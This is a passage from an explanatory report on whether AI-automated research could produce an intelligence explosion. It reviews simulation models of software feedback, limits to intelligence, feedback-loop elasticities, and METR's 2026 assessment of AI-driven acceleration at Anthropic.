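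Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they count each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress at the recent rate. That puts the ceiling 6 to 16 years of progress away.

### How the simulation works

The model keeps the number of chips fixed and follows software from one doubling to the next. Measured by the equivalent number of AI researchers, as in Forethought's earlier report, software has recently doubled about every three months by Davidson and Houlden's estimate. Full automation shortens that time at once, and feedback then changes the length of each further doubling:

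next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

The parameter *p* measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. At a *p* of 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. After each doubling of software, the model subtracts a fixed amount from *r*, chosen so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates until *r* falls to 1, then slows.

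| Parameter | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra labour, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up comes from 900 times as much research labour (30 copies at 30 times the speed). Five AI researchers who considered this scenario expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, or about 10 times for software alone. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a software speed-up of 15 times, with a factor of 2.8 from the extra copies and 5.5 from faster thinking. Faster thinking adds more because it doesn't cause researchers to duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some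 of the easiest improvements.

Their median for *p* combines duplicated work (a λ of 0.6) with the assumption that labour accounts for half of research input and computing power for experiments accounts for the rest. The model uses the Cobb–Douglas formula, so it puts no hard limit on what extra labour can achieve with a fixed number of experiments.

The range for *r* starts from historical estimates and already includes a reduction for limited computing power. It also depends on the assumed distance to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden lower their median from 1.7 to 1.2 because software will have moved closer to the ceiling by 2030. This step assumes that the ceiling is about ten orders of magnitude away. If it were only six away, the same arithmetic would lower *r* to 0.85, and progress would slow from the start. The simulation draws *r* and the distance independently, so it probably gives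 too little weight to both progress that fades early and very large explosions.

### Ten years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing computing power each produced half of recent AI progress. For software alone to fit three years of overall progress into one, it must therefore advance six times as fast as it has recently. The table compares their results with the share of draws in which the initial speed-up alone reaches that pace.

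| AI progress | Software pace needed | Initial speed-up large enough | Simulation result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 6 times | 60% | 57% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 18 times | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 20 times | 17% | 18% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 60 times | 0% | 12% |

The best-known result, a roughly 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, depends mainly on the initial speed-up. A company could achieve this without an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, since a large one-off speed-up would be enough if progress didn't then slow too much. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. It roughly doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and it is needed in every case of ten years in four months, because no draw has a large enough initial speed-up on its own.

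With every parameter at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next is only about 3% shorter. Progress accelerates until *r* falls to 1, which happens once software has improved by just under two orders of magnitude, a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. By then, feedback has raised the pace by at most a third, on top of the initial eightfold jump. If *r* starts at 3.6, progress accelerates over 72% of the distance, and each early doubling is about 14% shorter than the last.

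The ceiling matters most for the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one, which Davidson and Houlden put at about 20%. In 40% of draws, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, so software alone can't deliver that much at any speed. Thirty years of progress in one year would need a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away, or a new kind of AI that improves without large increases in effective compute.

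Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers to trust at most one significant figure. They give several reasons for caution:

- The model assumes smooth trends. It leaves out both a breakthrough that opens up a new approach and the chance that the current approach stops working soon after automation.
- It treats AI capability as a single number and doesn't represent how AI systems would find improvements.
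- It assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has recently. This may be optimistic if companies have to spend much of their computing power on producing good training data.
- It assumes that nobody pauses to check safety or to understand what the systems are doing.
- It leaves out any growth in the number of chips, which would make progress faster.

They also tested two variants. Allowing for the time needed to train new models changed the results by no more than two percentage points, partly because training runs can get longer again once progress slows, which makes the slowdown less sharp. Introducing AI gradually, so that earlier systems find some of the easy improvements first, also did not change the broad conclusion. But neither variant tests the estimate of the ceiling.

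### What if *r* stayed constant?

Chan and colleagues make a simpler calculation with no ceiling. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling of software then raises the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, close to the recent pace for training efficiency, progress reaches that speed in about a year and a half.

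This calculation, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, has no initial jump, so the whole tenfold increase comes from feedback and depends heavily on *r* staying constant. If *r* instead starts at 1.4 and falls steadily to zero at a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for only about three orders of magnitude, and its pace peaks at about 4.6 times the starting pace. The peak is about 2.3 times the starting pace if the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, and still only about nine times if it is 16 away.

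Nobody knows whether *r* would fall this way. It could stay high until software came close to the ceiling, in which case the tenfold increase would arrive nearly on schedule. It could also drop early if a few approaches account for most of the possible gains. Chan and colleagues say the tenfold increase would happen if *r* didn't fall first and no other bottleneck emerged.

The figure also depends on a λ above 1, which is implausible because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, a tenfold increase takes about 20 doublings and three years. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for *r* and *p*, the same increase would take about 66 doublings even if *r* never fell.

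### Does intelligence have an upper limit?

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter considers an intelligence explosion on fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this except that limited computing power limits a mind's intelligence. Davidson and Houlden's model also has a limit, so they disagree with Hutter about how far away that limit is.

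Hutter also asks whether intelligence would have a limit even with unlimited computing power. He uses a definition he developed with Shane Legg: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure scores an agent from 0 to 1 by its average performance across all the environments it might face, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. An idealised agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but real systems could come closer to it.

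Intelligence would have a limit in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because a player with a perfect strategy couldn't become any more intelligent, however fast its computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every possible game would take far too much computation, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching the limit.

A different scale can make the same progress look explosive. If perfect play scores 1, a program's score, *I*, can rise steadily towards 1 but never pass it. If we instead measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 100 to 1,000, and the measure goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because the last steps are tiny improvements in play, but he allows that a tiny advantage could still decide which of two competing agents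 survives.

As with physical limits, the distance to the upper limit of intelligence is what matters. Hutter doubts that humans are already near it, but can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with humans. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, reaches a similar conclusion from research on human expertise. It finds real limits to how well anyone can predict events, but suggests that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

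### Is faster thinking greater intelligence?

Like Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its whole environment ran a thousand times as fast, its members wouldn't notice any difference. They would do more in each hour of outside time without making better decisions.

Speeding up only the thinker is different, because the thinker then has more time to think between observations. Its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point, since it still has limited information. For example, suppose an AI researcher thinks 30 times as fast as a person, but its experiments take as long as before. During a one-hour experiment, it can think as much about what to try next as a person could in 30 hours, but it still has to wait for the result.

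Adding more thinkers doesn't necessarily produce greater intelligence either. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than a single ant, but he sees no clear link between the number of individuals making a decision and its quality.

Davidson and Houlden's scenario includes all three kinds of change. They cite a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold increase in effective compute, equivalent to six years of progress at the recent rate, might bring. A company that started with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. The increases in number and speed alone would provide 4,000 times as much research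 labour, but only the increase in ability clearly counts as greater intelligence in Hutter's sense.

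## Has AI research reached the threshold yet?

AI research crosses the threshold when better models speed it up enough to keep it accelerating without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies, and independent investigators had concluded that Anthropic, one of those companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Neither development shows that AI research has crossed the threshold.

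### Why counting AI-written code isn't enough

According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This share is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day and AI adds another 900, so that AI writes 90% of the code. The programmer gets ten times as much done if the extra lines are as useful as the first 100, but research hardly speeds up if they are charts and test scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

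The total amount of code is a better clue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models, and all of them imply that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if each line is as good as before. For example, if 1% more code raises research output by 0.4%, eight times as much code raises it 2.3-fold. Kwa gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. More code also takes more checking, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

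The threshold depends on how much more each better model helps than the one before it, while even a perfect measure of productivity would only show how much AI helps now. A company whose AI writes all of its code is still below the threshold if its next model barely speeds up research any further.

### A chain of three effects

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three effects:

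1. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI increases research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

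For the first effect, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their estimate implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the third, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

They found almost no evidence on the second effect, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

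The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop a little under 0.6.

### How firm is the 9%?

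Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The estimate also covers only people's own work, not the experiments they run. If researchers account for a third of research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, making them four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, and the loop would have to become about five times as strong to sustain itself. Naam similarly argues that it must become 5–10 times stronger.

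The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table applies the same formula to several estimates of that rate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, with research effort still assumed to triple every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research effort | Gain in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
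| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is above the threshold, but a gain of 3% is not. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%, and the figure doesn't measure how much research effort the AI coders added. But if effort grew faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort produced less progress, so the threshold is higher.

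The paper concludes that feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger, since recent models have added much more to research productivity than early ones did. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that crossed the threshold could drop below it again. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Repeatedly halving the computing power that the second process needs reduces the total from 2 units to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, but never below 1. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, however much AI improves the second process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

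### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" about 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). To calculate this figure, Anthropic derived 378 categories of R&D from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

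Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Leading a task means doing most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The increase is striking, but both the records and the ratings come from Anthropic and its models. The index also measures how much work AI does, rather than how much it speeds up research. Moving everyone to the other 74% of tasks would raise research capacity by only 35% if people did those tasks without help and the tasks were strict complements. With the elasticity Tadepalli uses, capacity would rise about 2.2-fold. The actual gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of those tasks.

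Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by comparing its research decisions with human researchers'. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI's results are mixed. Chan and colleagues note that its GPT-6 model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

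Staff surveys give the largest estimates. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures come from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to judge such gains accurately.

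Even if the answers were accurate, it would be hard to work out from them how fast progress is. When staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess of about fivefold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, a 12-fold productivity gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.9 times as fast on Redwood's.

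### Is Anthropic improving its models faster?

A more direct test is to measure the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe AI had sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company then gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data to examine that claim.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest public evidence so far. METR examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on staff and computing power, and interviews with about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

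The result depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Rodriguez reports that METR's overall judgement is that the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR doesn't think any of these could explain why it lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

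Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

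Another reason for caution is that progress has sped up this much before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code then. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress.

The other reason is that benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real work from its own organisation. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this gap by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate by themselves while broad ones lag behind.

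### Can a loop below the threshold double the pace?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, also sets a threshold at twice the usual pace. Progress has to be twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the company already has. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation.

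AI research could cross Anthropic's line without reaching the threshold for an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress as long as staff and computing power keep growing. The feedback multiplies the progress that people and chips would have made anyway by 1 ÷ (1 − the strength of the loop), just as feedback in a reactor below the threshold multiplies the outside supply of neutrons.

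| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration METR measured, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. A loop with a strength of about 0.4 would eventually produce that effect. That strength is between the staff survey's values of roughly 0.2 and 0.6, which depend on how much of the research input comes from people.

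The calculation assumes that the pace has stopped rising. If it is still rising, the loop could be stronger, possibly above 1. METR found that AI's contribution had grown over time and saw no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would block further acceleration in the next year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's caution that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

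A year of data may be too little to tell whether the pace is still rising. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 28.5. It would gain about 7.1 points every quarter after a one-off speed-up, but might gain 5.3, 6.4, 7.6 and then 9.2 points if progress kept accelerating. Both paths add up to 28.5 points and never differ by more than 2.6 points during the year. By comparison, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly 7 points wide.

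### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

Some prominent people say the process is already under way. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the takeoff has started", although he called the feedback at the time only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. After METR's investigation, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds, which the threshold is meant to determine.

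Chan and colleagues were more cautious in September 2026. They wrote that productivity gains from automating AI research hadn't yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Their group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so some people inside the leading companies shared this view. In May, Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast was about full automation, which wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

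The assessment by Chan and colleagues isn't independent evidence, because it relies on Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Both came out before METR's findings on Anthropic. Those findings make it more likely that feedback has strengthened since then, but they don't overturn the conclusion, because a loop well below the threshold could produce the measured speed-up.

People disagree partly because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. According to the METR note, some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and others only for fully autonomous development. It has clearly begun by the first definition but not by the third, since Anthropic's index rates no research work as fully autonomous. The second definition is closest to an intelligence explosion, and the public data can't yet confirm that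 the feedback is that strong.

### Which measurements would reveal a crossing?

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar but more detailed list. The table compares the main items with what companies have released.

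| Measurement | What it would show | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Research gain from each better model | The least certain link in the loop | Staff surveys and amounts of code |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Part of the return to research effort | Benchmark scores, but little about the computing power used for training since 2024 |
| Spending on people, experiments and running AI | How fast research effort is growing | Isolated figures, such as OpenAI's 100-fold rise |
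| Share of technical advances produced by AI | How much of the research AI does | Partial measures, such as Anthropic's index |
| Pace of progress, adjusted for growth in staff and chips | Whether progress is accelerating by itself | METR's findings on Anthropic, with most of the key evidence redacted |

McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. A single figure for the current pace, even an accurate one, won't be enough to show that AI research has crossed the threshold. A series of figures over time would be more useful, especially if the pace kept rising by more than growth in staff and chips could explain.

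The first row needs a controlled trial. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare what they achieve. If the newer model scores two points higher on the index, the teams using it would have to get about a third more research done to meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point is approaching 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper survey on a related question, how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Research managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.
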